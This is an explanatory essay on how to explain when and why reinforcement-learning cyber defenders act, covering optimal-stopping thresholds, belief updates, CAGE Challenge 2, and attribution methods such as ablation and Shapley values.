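# Explaining when and why a reinforcement-learning agent responds to a sudden cyber attack

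## What does a defender decide when it times a response, and what would an explanation have to say?

An autonomous cyber defender is a program that watches a computer network and responds to intruders by itself. It may revoke credentials, isolate a machine or block traffic. One way to build such a program is reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The result is often a neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for its actions from the numbers inside it. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 of its papers. The timing of a response to an intrusion matters as much as the choice of action, because a delay gives the attacker time to spread and a hasty response cuts off customers unnecessarily.

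In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) study an organisation whose customers reach its servers through one public gateway. Every 30 seconds the defender receives three counts: severe alerts from the intrusion detection system (software that flags suspicious traffic), milder warnings, and login attempts. It can take three measures, always in this order: revoking all user certificates, dropping traffic from the addresses that the detection system has flagged, and blocking the gateway, which shuts out the attacker and every customer.

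Suppose the alert counts on this network rise and fall for forty minutes while the defender does nothing. Then an attacker who avoids noisy password guessing runs a ping scan (a small message to each address to see which machines answer), breaks into a server through a software flaw and leaves a back door. The alerts barely rise. The defender revokes the certificates, drops the flagged addresses a little later, and soon after that blocks the gateway, and service stops. An operator sees that the alert counts differ little from those half an hour earlier and asks why the defender acted now.

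### The loop behind the decision

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the defender) receives an observation and takes an action at each time-step. During training it also receives a reward, a number that the designers use to express what they want. One run from start to finish is an episode. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward per episode. Hammar and Stadler ran 10,000 training episodes against each type of attacker. Nobody labelled the right time-step for blocking the gateway, so the policy had to learn its timing from the reward.

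The defender cannot see the attacker directly, only counts of events such as alerts and failed logins, which ordinary customers also cause. The usual way to handle this partial observation is to condense the whole history into a belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything observed so far. The belief rises when the latest counts are more common during intrusions than in quiet times, and falls when they are clearly more common in quiet times. Because the belief also depends on earlier counts, the same three counts can leave the defender waiting at one step and acting at another, when the belief was already higher. Hammar and Stadler calculate this probability explicitly and feed it to the policy. A neural network that works from raw observations produces no such number for an operator to inspect.

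### Waiting, false alarms and delay

At every step the defender in this example has two options, which Hammar and Stadler label "stop" (take the next measure) and "continue". Forty quiet minutes contain eighty decisions to wait, and each needs a reason as much as the decision to block does. In *Automated Cyber Defence*, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) distinguish single-step response, which considers only the next moment, from sequential response, which also considers what comes later. They exclude pure intrusion detection because a detector raises an alert but takes no action. Blocking the gateway, unlike repeating an alert, disrupts the service and changes everything the defender observes afterwards.

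A defender can raise a false alarm by acting before any intrusion has begun, or it can act too late. Delay is the time from the start of the intrusion to the action. Reducing false alarms tends to increase delay, and vice versa, and the reward determines how much of one is worth accepting to reduce the other. For the simplest attacker in Hammar and Stadler's study, which a single defensive measure stops, the defender earns 1 point for each step of normal service and loses a net 9 points for each step it waits during an intrusion. Acting ends the episode and earns 12.5 points if an intrusion is under way, or nothing if not.

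An intrusion begins with probability 0.01 at each step, so a defender that acts before one has begun gives up, on average, 100 steps of service and the 12.5 points it could have earned later. Compared with perfect foresight, this false alarm loses 112.5 points. Delay during an intrusion loses 9 points a step, so the false alarm is as bad as responding twelve or thirteen steps late, a little over six minutes. The alerts contain none of this information. If the designers had valued service less, training would have favoured earlier action on the same evidence, so a full explanation of the timing has to include the values they chose.

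Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing the best moment to act when waiting and acting both have drawbacks. Hammar and Stadler report how often a defender acts too early and how long after the start of the intrusion it completes its last measure. A simple rule that acts on every alert did significantly worse than the policies they trained, which did nearly as well as an ideal defender that knows the exact start time. The trained policies acted too early more often against the two quieter attackers, as one would expect, since the alerts those attackers cause mostly overlap with those from ordinary traffic. There is less evidence from anything like a working network than from simulation. Each evaluation used 500 simulated episodes but only five on an emulated network, where software containers ran actual services and the attacker launched actual exploits.

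### Two ways for an attack to come without warning

In the example, the defender can neither see nor predict when an intrusion starts. The chance that one starts at the next time-step is one in a hundred, no matter how long the network has been quiet, so the defender cannot learn to expect an attack at a particular time. It can still learn what an intrusion looks like once it has begun. Hammar and Stadler's attackers follow fixed scripts, and the defender's information about alerts during an intrusion comes from recordings of those same scripts, which are part of a set of 21,000 recorded time-steps.

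A new type of attack is a separate problem because its traces may not resemble the recordings. The defender's belief would then rest on the wrong comparison, whenever the attack started. An explanation such as "the belief had become high enough to act" could describe the policy exactly and still be a poor guide to what was happening on the network. Hammar and Stadler list the unchanging attacker among the limits of their work. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) addresses new types of attack directly and investigates how well learned network defences generalise.

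### What the operator may be asking

"Why now?" has neighbours, and it is easy to answer one of them by mistake. After the gateway goes down, the operator may want to know any of the following:

- Why this action? The defender could perhaps have isolated one server.
- Why on this evidence? Some of the alerts and logins counted for more than others.
- Why now, and not ten minutes earlier or five minutes later?
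- What would have changed the decision?
- What does the agent expect next, with the block and without it?

In Hammar and Stadler's set-up, the designers fixed the order of the measures and the defender learned only when to take them, so "why this action?" has an uninteresting answer. Other defenders choose among many actions, and for them the question is usually contrastive ("why A and not B?"). *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) traces the interest in this form to Miller, who in 2019 counted contrast among the key properties of a good explanation, and lists several methods that compare two actions in a given state. "Why now?" is also contrastive, but the alternative is the same action at another time, so an explanation has to compare taking it in several states, some of which never occurred.

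In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built an interface that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" for a trained agent, and tried it on a taxi, a box-stacking robot and the choice of HIV drugs. The answer to "When?" gives the general conditions under which the agent takes an action. To find them, they fit a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no tests, to the agent's policy and read off the ranges of values that lead to the action. For the gateway, the answer might be "when severe alerts exceed a certain number and two measures are already spent". That helps the operator see which condition has just become true, but it doesn't explain why the threshold isn't lower, which depends on how much harm false alarms and delays do.

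A counterfactual answers the fourth question. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the usual definition, the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output, must be adapted for agents that act in sequence. For example, the defender might have kept the gateway open if there had been fewer login attempts in the last 30 seconds, a quieter 15 minutes before that, or an earlier decision to revoke certificates. An explanation confined to the current input would leave out the last two.

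*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits an agent's estimate of future reward into the amounts it expects at each coming step. In the Atari game Seaquest, the method compares firing with doing nothing. Firing brings the reward sooner, but the two forecasts then agree again, so waiting loses no reward in the long run. If an intruder were already inside a network, a defender's forecasts for acting and waiting would remain different, and a chart of them could show the operator how much the agent expected to lose by waiting. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the expected outcomes of the learned policy with those of any alternative policy, which could be the same policy acting two steps later. Neither paper applies the idea to a network under attack.

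### Why explaining one alert is not enough

Much security software labels each packet or log entry as harmless or malicious, and an explanation points to the features that produced the label. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that most explanation methods in cybersecurity still deal with static predictions of this kind rather than policies that unfold over time. The paper makes this claim to motivate its own design, but the rest of the literature gives little reason to doubt it.

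The classifier's tools carry over in part. As Gajcin and Dusparic point out, a policy also takes in features and produces a single result, so a method that scores each input's contribution (an attribution method) can be run on it unchanged. This helps answer "why on this evidence?", but it falls short when the cause lies outside the current observation. In their example, an agent on a grid turns right because it picked up a blue key some moves earlier and the blue lock is on that side. Nothing in the current square explains the turn. Similarly, the defender could use the third measure, the block, only because it had already used the other two. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, note more generally that an agent reaches a state only because of what it did in the previous one, while a classifier treats each case separately. An explanation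 of timing must therefore include that chain, as well as the agent's aims, since two defenders with identical histories but different rewards may act at different moments.

### Readable policies, post-hoc explanations and the question of truth

Researchers can explain a policy in two ways. They can give it a readable form that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or an instruction to act once the belief reaches a fixed level. Or they can train a policy that isn't readable and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc methods include computing attribution scores and training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy and is read in its place. Saulières found 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate, and notes that the field has not agreed on how to classify its methods.

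A post-hoc explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong about the policy. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language software, distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness (also called fidelity), how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. It suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Suppose an operator reads that the defender blocked the gateway because of repeated login attempts. This is plausible because security analysts think in those terms. But if the network actually reacted to a harmless surge in warnings, the operator has learned to trust the defender for a false reason and will be unprepared for the next surge.

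Checking whether an explanation is faithful is hard because no one can directly observe a neural network's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests are indirect, rest on different assumptions, and can give results that vary with the task and the model. A readable policy avoids this problem for the rule itself, but someone still has to explain how the belief reached its value.

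### CybORG and CAGE Challenge 2

Many of the defenders that researchers have since tried to explain were trained on a single simulated network in CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, where an attacker and a defender take turns. The CAGE working group of TTCP, a defence-research partnership of five countries including Australia, released the simulator through its *Call for Submissions*, with a scenario and an open invitation to researchers. A team called CardiffUni won the second contest in the series, CAGE Challenge 2, which ran from April to July 2022 according to the organisers' page, TTCP's *cage challenge*.

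*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the scenario's network, which supports a factory and has three subnets, or separate sections. One holds ordinary user machines. Another holds the servers those users rely on and the machine the defender works from. The third holds three operational machines and the operational server, which the attacker wants to reach and disrupt. To take over a machine, the attacker has to find it, identify the services it runs, exploit a flaw in one of them, and then usually escalate to root access, which gives full control.

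The defender picks one of 145 actions at each step, most of them a choice of measure plus a choice of target. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or analyse one machine in depth. It can set up a decoy, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. "Remove" throws the attacker off a machine, but only before the attacker has root access there. "Restore" returns the machine to a clean state and works in either case, at the price of a penalty. The reward for each step is never positive:

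reward = −0.1 × (user machines under root control − 1) − (servers under root control) − (1 if the defender restores) − 10 × (1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server)

The "− 1" accounts for the one user machine that the attacker holds from the beginning and the defender cannot win back. There are three scripted attackers. B-line knows the network in advance and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without that knowledge and explores each subnet machine by machine before moving on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves the network alone when the attacker is inactive. The organisers ran each pairing for 1,000 episodes at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

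B-line and Meander already have a foothold at step one, so the start of the intrusion is not hidden, and a false alarm in the strict sense can occur only against Sleep. Almost all the submitted defenders scored a perfect zero against Sleep, and Kiely and colleagues conclude that they recognised the absence of a threat. The score supports only the narrower conclusion that the defenders did not restore machines needlessly, because needless decoys and removals carry no penalty.

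Timing still matters in the middle of an episode. Once the attacker has exploited a machine, "remove" works until the attacker escalates, which may be the next move. After that only "restore" works, and it carries a 1-point penalty. The defender loses the same amount when the attacker controls a server for one step or an ordinary user machine for ten. A defender may therefore have reason to leave an intruder on a user machine for a while, unless the attacker can use that machine to do more damage elsewhere.

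## When is the rule for acting simple enough to explain itself?

A defender's timing needs no separate explanation if a person can read the rule it follows. The gateway defender in the opening example comes close. Its policy has one number for each measure, and it takes the next measure when its estimated probability that an intrusion is under way reaches the number for that measure. Hammar and Stadler used this form to speed up training, not to help operators, after arguing mathematically that a more complicated policy could not earn a higher reward.

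### Two states and two options

The network in the model is in one of two hidden states, intrusion or no intrusion. Every episode starts without an intrusion. An intrusion has a 1 in 100 chance of starting at each 30-second step, so the average wait is 50 minutes. It continues until the defender has taken the number of measures needed to stop that attacker, which the designers fix in advance at one, two or three. Taking the last measure ends the episode, even if no intrusion has begun.

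The rewards for the simplest attacker extend to the other two. Waiting earns the usual 1 point for service, but during an intrusion it also loses 10 points divided by the number of measures the attacker requires. Acting earns no service point. During an intrusion, it earns 12.5 points divided by the number of measures the defender has left, including the current one.

| Measures the attacker requires | Waiting one step during an intrusion | Each measure during an intrusion, in order |
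|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 12.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 6.25, then 12.5 |
| 3 | −2.33 | 4.17, then 6.25, then 12.5 |

With these numbers, a step of delay adds the least loss against the attacker who is hardest to stop. If the defender responds slowly to that attacker, part of the reason is how the designers divided up the loss.

### From alert counts to a belief

At each step, the defender first raises its belief slightly, because an intrusion may have begun since the last step. It then updates the belief using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the new counts of alerts and logins are during an intrusion than without one. This ratio comes from the recorded traffic. The calculation is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of an intrusion divided by the probability of none. A belief of 0.75, for example, corresponds to odds of 3.

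new odds = likelihood ratio × (old odds + 0.01) / 0.99

Hammar and Stadler write the same update in terms of probabilities. They cap the three counts at 600, 300 and 100, which still allows about 18 million readings at every step. The update reduces each reading to one ratio and the whole history to one belief. The agent should make the same decision whenever the belief and the number of measures left are the same, even if the logs look very different.

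The 0.01 in the formula makes the belief rise when the counts carry no information. If every reading were equally likely with and without an intrusion, the belief would pass 0.75 after 138 steps, a little over an hour, and a defender with that threshold would act without evidence. Quiet readings normally prevent this. If each one is half as likely during an intrusion as without one, the belief settles at about 0.01.

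### The threshold theorem

If a single measure ends the intrusion, Hammar and Stadler's theorem guarantees that there is a threshold such that it is optimal to act when the belief is at or above it and to wait otherwise. With several measures, each has its own threshold, and the thresholds rise from the first measure to the last. It should therefore take less suspicion to revoke certificates than to block the gateway. This makes sense because revoking certificates interrupts service for one step, while blocking the gateway gives up all later service.

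The result for several measures assumes that the alerts satisfy a condition called total positivity of order 2 (TP2). Under this condition, a higher alert count must never be weaker evidence of an intrusion than a lower one. If 200 alerts are three times as likely during an intrusion as without one, then 300 alerts must be at least three times as likely. With only two hidden states, relabelling the readings from least to most suspicious would always satisfy the condition. The condition is useful to an operator because it lets them treat more alerts as more suspicious. Hammar and Stadler judged it reasonable after looking at their recorded distributions.

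The proof for one measure compares acting and waiting at every possible belief. The expected reward for acting now is 12.5 times the belief, which is a straight line when plotted against the belief. Waiting is harder to value because the defender can follow many plans afterwards, such as "wait three steps, then act if there are more than 200 alerts". Each plan earns one average amount if an intrusion is under way and another if not, so its expected reward is also a straight line. The defender can pick the best plan for its belief, so the value of waiting at each belief is given by the highest line at that point. The resulting curve can only bend upwards.

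A straight line can lie on or above such a curve over only one unbroken stretch of beliefs. That stretch must include a belief of 1, because a defender that is certain of an intrusion gains nothing by losing 9 points first and collecting the same 12.5 points later. Acting is therefore best from some threshold all the way up to certainty. (The printed proof has 50 points instead of 12.5 at this step, but the conclusion is the same.)

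For several measures, Hammar and Stadler use induction: they build up the value of each belief by looking one step further ahead in each round. The aim is to show that the advantage of acting grows with the belief and also with the number of measures left. The immediate advantage is

belief × (12.5 / measures left + 10 / measures required) − 1

which does grow with the belief. But it shrinks as the number of measures left rises, and the induction begins by treating this term as zero.

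A small calculation shows that this gap matters. Suppose the attacker requires two measures and the alerts carry no information, which TP2 permits. At a belief of 0.225 with one measure left, the defender should act now, which earns 2.81 points on average, compared with 2.78 for waiting one step. With both measures left, the defender should wait one step and then use them in consecutive steps, which earns 4.33 points, compared with 4.32 for starting now. This reverses the order of the thresholds in the theorem. The difference is tiny and the case is extreme, but an explanation shouldn't rely on that order. The proof for a single measure is unaffected.

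### Learning the thresholds by trial and error

The theorem does not give the thresholds' values. Those depend on the rewards, on how often intrusions begin and on how clearly the alerts reveal them. Hammar and Stadler find the values with an algorithm called T-SPSA, short for threshold simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which works as follows:

1. Start with random thresholds.
2. Toss a coin for each threshold to decide whether to nudge it up or down.
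3. Run one simulated episode with the nudged thresholds, and another with every nudge reversed.
4. Compare the total rewards, and move the thresholds a little in the direction that earned more.
5. Repeat with gradually smaller nudges and moves.

Each update takes two episodes, no matter how many thresholds there are. A single pair of episodes is unreliable, since an intrusion may begin early in one and late in the other, but the errors tend to average out over thousands of updates. The algorithm can settle on values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Hammar and Stadler run it several times from different starting points.

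This procedure can explain why the threshold isn't lower. In simulation, slightly lower thresholds earned less reward on average. An operator who wants more detail could run the simulator with the threshold at 0.6 and count the extra false alarms.

During training, the defender's choice is slightly random near the threshold, because the algorithm needs small changes in the threshold to have gradual effects. With a threshold of 0.75, the defender acts about 4% of the time at a belief of 0.72, half the time at 0.75, and about 97% of the time at 0.78. In the rare cases where it acts just below the threshold, an accurate explanation has to include chance.

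### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The defender starts with a belief of 0, an intrusion begins with probability 0.01 at each step, and the threshold is 0.75. Two suspicious readings arrive in a row, each 20 times more likely during an intrusion than without one.

| Step | Belief before the reading | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
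| 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.17 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.18 | 20 | 0.81 | Act |

This table fully answers an operator who asks why the defender acted when it did. The defender acted at the second step because its belief in an intrusion first passed 0.75 then. It did not act 30 seconds earlier because one such reading was too little evidence to overcome a starting probability of 1 in 100. For the first reading to trigger the action by itself, it would have had to be about 300 times more likely during an intrusion than at other times.

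By the same arithmetic, any one of three changes would have made the defender wait. The first is if the second reading had been less than about 14 times as likely during an intrusion as without one. The second is if the first reading had been equally likely with or without an intrusion, because the belief would then have reached only 0.29. The third is if the designers had assumed that intrusions begin with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.01, which gives a final belief of 0.30.

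This also resolves the operator's puzzle in the opening example, where the alert counts looked much like those from half an hour before. Suppose one reading with a ratio of 20 had appeared then, followed by quiet readings with a ratio of one half. The belief would have risen to 0.17 and fallen to about 0.02 within two minutes, without coming near the threshold.

These answers are faithful because they use the policy's own calculation rather than a surrogate. However, the likelihood ratio combines severe alerts, warnings and logins, so it doesn't show which of the three mattered most. The threshold also doesn't show how much the defender expected to gain from one more reading, although the value of waiting includes that gain. Small decision trees and behaviour trees are also readable policies, but one to three numbers are enough here.

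### An older problem: detecting a change

Statisticians had studied a closely related problem, called quickest change detection, for decades. An observer watches a stream of measurements whose pattern changes at an unknown moment, and tries to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many false ones. A factory might use quickest change detection to notice that a machine has started producing faulty parts.

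Shiryaev's rule, published in 1963, assumes a known probability that the change occurs at each step. It updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a fixed threshold. With a single measure, the gateway defender's rule has the same form. CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, doesn't need a prior probability of change. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm if the sum passes a preset level. The two readings in the example would each add about 3, for a total of about 6. CUSUM's explanation for an alarm would be "this much evidence has built up since things last looked normal".

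Both rules require someone to set the threshold beforehand, while T-SPSA learns it from the reward. The gateway problem also continues after the defender's first action, because the defender may have other measures left and must decide when to use each.

An earlier paper, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022), shows that a threshold can emerge without anyone building it in. Hammar and Stadler gave the defender only one measure, blocking the gateway, and trained it with a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. They found that they could express the resulting policies as thresholds. However, their simulated intrusions began with probability 0.2 per step. At that rate, the defender's belief that an intrusion has begun passes 0.75 after seven uninformative readings, so much of the rise in belief came from the passage of time. When intrusions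 are rarer, the defender has to rely more on alerts.

### How well the learned thresholds performed

For the main study, Hammar and Stadler emulated a network of 31 components and recorded about a week of its traffic. One defensive measure was enough to stop the loudest of the three scripted attackers, while the two quieter ones required two and three.

Hammar and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker and repeated the process with five random seeds. The learned policies prevented nearly all intrusions and performed similarly on the emulated network and in simulation. However, each evaluation included only five emulated episodes, which is too few to measure rare failures, and these matter a great deal when a defender can shut down a service.

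Hammar and Stadler also compared T-SPSA with three other ways of finding a policy, all in simulation:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that here trained a small neural network. It came close to the best possible reward within an hour, as T-SPSA did, but T-SPSA got there significantly faster.
- Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) tries to calculate the optimal policy from a full model of the problem. It did not finish in the time allowed.
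- Shiryaev's rule, with one threshold of 0.75 for all measures, earned less than T-SPSA. Hammar and Stadler had chosen 0.75 by searching over possible values.

The PPO result matters most for explanation because, on this problem, a policy that a person can read as a few numbers did about as well as a neural network. The comparison with Shiryaev's rule is less clear. Hammar and Stadler attribute T-SPSA's lead to its use of several thresholds, but this can't explain any lead against the loudest attacker. A single measure stops that attacker, so both methods use one threshold and can differ only in its value and in the slight blurring.

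The learned policies also did significantly better than Snort, a common intrusion detection system, dropping suspicious traffic by its own rules. Snort drops individual packets and does not choose between "stop" and "continue", so Hammar and Stadler counted every 100 dropped packets as one defensive measure. The size of the gap depends partly on that conversion.

### A faithful explanation of a mistaken belief

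The likelihood ratios can also become wrong without a new type of attack. Suppose the company installs software that makes harmless traffic set off more alerts. The defender still treats the second reading as 20 times more likely during an intrusion than without one, but the correct ratio is now 5. With that ratio, the belief would have reached only 0.52 and the defender would have waited. The worked example would still describe the defender's reasoning correctly, even though the action was a mistake.

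A related problem is that the update treats readings that come close together as independent evidence, given the state of the network. A faulty program might cause a harmless surge that lasts for several minutes, and the defender would count the same surge again at every step. In the example, two readings with a ratio of 20 each count as evidence of 400 to 1. If both came from one surge, the real evidence might be closer to 20 to 1. The emulated network can expose this error, at least for the traffic it reproduces, but the simulator can't, because it draws each reading independently from the same distributions that the defender uses.

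The assumed frequency of intrusions also affects the timing. An intrusion every 50 minutes is convenient for training but far too frequent for most organisations. With about one intrusion a year, the probability would be close to one in a million. The defender in the example would need five readings with a ratio of 20, instead of two, before its belief passed 0.75. Because each reading multiplies the odds, this would delay the response by only a minute and a half, but it could prevent many false alarms. The best threshold would probably change as well.

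Hammar and Stadler acknowledge the limits of assuming a fixed attacker and a fixed order of measures. Each policy also had the advantage of training against the attacker it later faced, with the required number of measures known in advance. A defender in real use would have to infer the type of attacker from the alerts, and a single belief about whether an intrusion is under way may not be enough for that.

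### An attacker who chooses the moment

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold and can work out the defender's belief can exploit the threshold by continuing until the belief is just below it, then stopping. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) therefore models the problem as a game in which the attacker adapts too. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) presents a fuller version.

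In the 2023 game, the attacker chooses when to begin the intrusion and may end it at any time. The attacker knows whether an intrusion is under way and everything the defender knows, including the alerts and past measures. The defender sees only a total of alerts weighted by priority. The defender has seven measures in a fixed order, starting with revoking certificates, then dropping more and more of the suspicious traffic, and finally blocking the gateway. Each measure raises the chance that the intrusion fails, but only the last is certain to end it.

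Against any one attacker strategy, the defender still has a best policy made of thresholds if the alerts meet the TP2 condition. Hammar and Stadler checked this condition more thoroughly than before. It amounts to about 72 million inequalities for their fitted alert distributions, and almost all of them held. The attacker's best timing also follows thresholds. The attacker delays an intrusion while the defender is likely to act, and abandons one when that likelihood becomes too high.

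Training alternates between the two sides. The defender learns thresholds that work well against the attacker's current strategy, the attacker does the same against the defender's, and both then mix their newest thresholds with all their earlier ones. Over many rounds, their strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The resulting policies are random, so at the same belief the defender sometimes acts and sometimes waits, which makes its timing harder to exploit.

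The learned defender held intrusions to an average of two steps, compared with three for Snort. A rule that acted on every alert kept the average close to zero, but only because it tended to use up all its measures before the attacker began. On the emulated network, the learned defender blocked more of the attacker's traffic than the other rules did, but also slightly more customer traffic than Snort did. The fixed rules got worse as the attacker adapted to them, while the learned defender improved.

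A randomized policy gives a weaker answer to "why now?" Suppose the defender acts at a belief of 0.4, where its policy is to act three times in ten. The belief explains why it could act, but it acted at this step rather than the next by chance. An operator can still check whether three in ten is sensible at that belief, which means judging the policy over many cases rather than one action.

The belief is also harder to justify. In the earlier model, an intrusion began with a fixed probability of 0.01 per step. Here the defender has to use the probability that the attacker would choose to begin now, which depends on the attacker's strategy. The same alerts can therefore produce different beliefs under different assumptions about the attacker. The simulator gives the defender that strategy during training, but a real attacker would not reveal it.

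The order of the thresholds is uncertain in this study too. Hammar and Stadler write that the learned defender is less likely to act when it has more measures left and that their theorem predicts this, but the theorem as printed implies the opposite. The error could be in the description or in the policy, so an operator should read the thresholds from the trained defender rather than infer them from the theory.

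### Beyond a single threshold

Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), revises the original study and extends it to larger problems. He simplifies the reward so that every measure taken during an intrusion earns the same amount, although this does not rule out the reversed order in the earlier calculation. He also proves that if the defender keeps waiting, its belief that an intrusion has begun eventually approaches 1, because an intrusion is certain to begin and evidence of it builds up. An optimal defender in this model therefore always acts eventually, so an operator can ask only when it acts.

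Later chapters relax some of the assumptions that made the rule so short. One divides the defence of a large network into smaller problems, and another lets the defender revise its assumptions about the attacker as it gathers evidence. For CAGE Challenge 2, where the defender must choose both a defensive measure and a machine at each step, Hammar uses a tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current situation and picks the action with the best average result. The choice then depends on thousands of simulated futures, so the operator has no short list of thresholds to read.

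## Which observations made the agent act?

A defender that chooses among many countermeasures and machines usually runs on a neural network, which has no thresholds for an operator to read. Attribution scores partly make up for this by estimating how much each input influenced the agent's choice. An operator might learn from them that one failed login mattered more than forty warnings elsewhere. The simplest method is ablation, which means removing an input and measuring how the agent's output changes.

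### Removing an input

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined which observations led defenders trained on CAGE Challenge 2 to act. The basic observation is a string of 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. Two bits record whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the machine, and the other two record the attacker's level of access (none, user or administrator).

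The defender trained against Meander normally scored about −18 over 100 steps. Its mean reward fell to about −45 when Foley and colleagues hid the scan information, and to −781 when they hid the access level. A loss of nearly 8 points a step is possible only if the attacker repeatedly disrupts the operational server, so the defence had failed.

The defender clearly needs to know the attacker's access level, but it may need this to choose a target rather than to time its response. "Remove" and "restore" both require a target, and a defender that doesn't know which machines the attacker holds will choose badly whenever it acts. Foley and colleagues conclude that their agents are "aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts", but the ablation can't establish this. They also hid the information for the whole episode, so the loss combines the effects of 100 decisions and can't be used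 to explain any one of them.

The results also depend on how the designers encode the observation. Foley and colleagues trained two defenders against B-line, one with the original bits and one with a compressed version containing two numbers per machine. Both also received a signal showing whether their last action had succeeded. Hiding this signal roughly doubled the first defender's losses and tripled the second's. The first relied most on the access level, while the second performed worst without the scan information.

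### Measuring sensitivity

Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. Software can calculate this slope quickly, for every input at once. Researchers often use it to explain how neural networks classify images, and have extended it to agents that play video games. In both cases the scores form a heat map of the image, called a saliency map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes other saliency maps made by blurring a patch of the screen or masking an object, both of which are small ablations.

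A slope describes only how the output changes near the current input, which is misleading when the decision is clear-cut. During training, for example, the gateway defender has a slightly blurred threshold of 0.75. Raising its belief from 0.75 to 0.76 increases the chance of acting from 50% to about 75%, but raising it from 0.81 to 0.82 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point because the defender is already almost certain to act. At 0.81 the belief would therefore get a gradient score close to zero, even though it triggered the action.

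### Sharing out the credit

Ablation has trouble with inputs that work together or back each other up. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. Let F be the set of all n inputs, and let v(C) be the output when the policy knows only the inputs in a subset C. The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = sum over all C ⊆ F without i of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

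where |C| is the number of inputs in C. Imagine revealing the inputs to the policy one at a time. The second bracket is the change when i joins the inputs already revealed, and the first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of revealing i, over every order.

Suppose a defender's probability of blocking the gateway depends on two alerts, one for a suspicious program and one for a failed login:

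| Alerts the policy knows about | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| Login only | 0.10 |
| Program only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The program alert adds 0.28 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes after the login alert, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.54. The login alert adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.34. The two values sum to 0.88, which is the rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.90. Ablation would give the alerts 0.80 and 0.60, a total of 1.40, because it counts their joint effect twice. If either alert were enough to raise the probability to 0.90, ablation would give both of them zero, while each Shapley value would be 0.44.

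Shapley proved that no other formula has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total change, inputs with identical effects get identical scores, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and the scores for a weighted mixture of two games are the same mixture of their separate scores. Calculating the scores exactly is impractical because a 52-bit observation has about 4.5 quadrillion subsets, so software has to estimate them from a sample of those subsets.

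Foley and colleagues used SHAP, a popular package for this, and reported that access level ranked first and scan information second for all their defenders. This ranking matches the ablation results for the Meander defender but fits poorly with those for the compressed-input defender, which did worst without the scan information.

Sampling also has to start again for every new decision. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train one network to estimate what the policy would do with inputs missing, and a second to output the Shapley values directly. After training, each explanation is quick to produce, which would suit an operator with 30 seconds between decisions. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the values are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, which real training cannot guarantee.

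### The action, the forecast or the result

The formula divides up whatever quantity a researcher chooses. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this could be the probability of an action, the agent's estimate of its future reward (the value estimate), or the reward it can actually expect to earn. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that these quantities can give contradictory scores and that earlier studies had confused them.

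In one example, an agent moves through a small grid where going north is always best. In one square, knowing its vertical position lowers the agent's value estimate from 8.5 to 8, so the position gets a score of −0.5 for that estimate. But the agent would go north whether or not it knew its position. In another example, a road sign makes an agent turn left at a junction where both routes are equally short, so the sign should get credit for the turn but not for the length of the journey.

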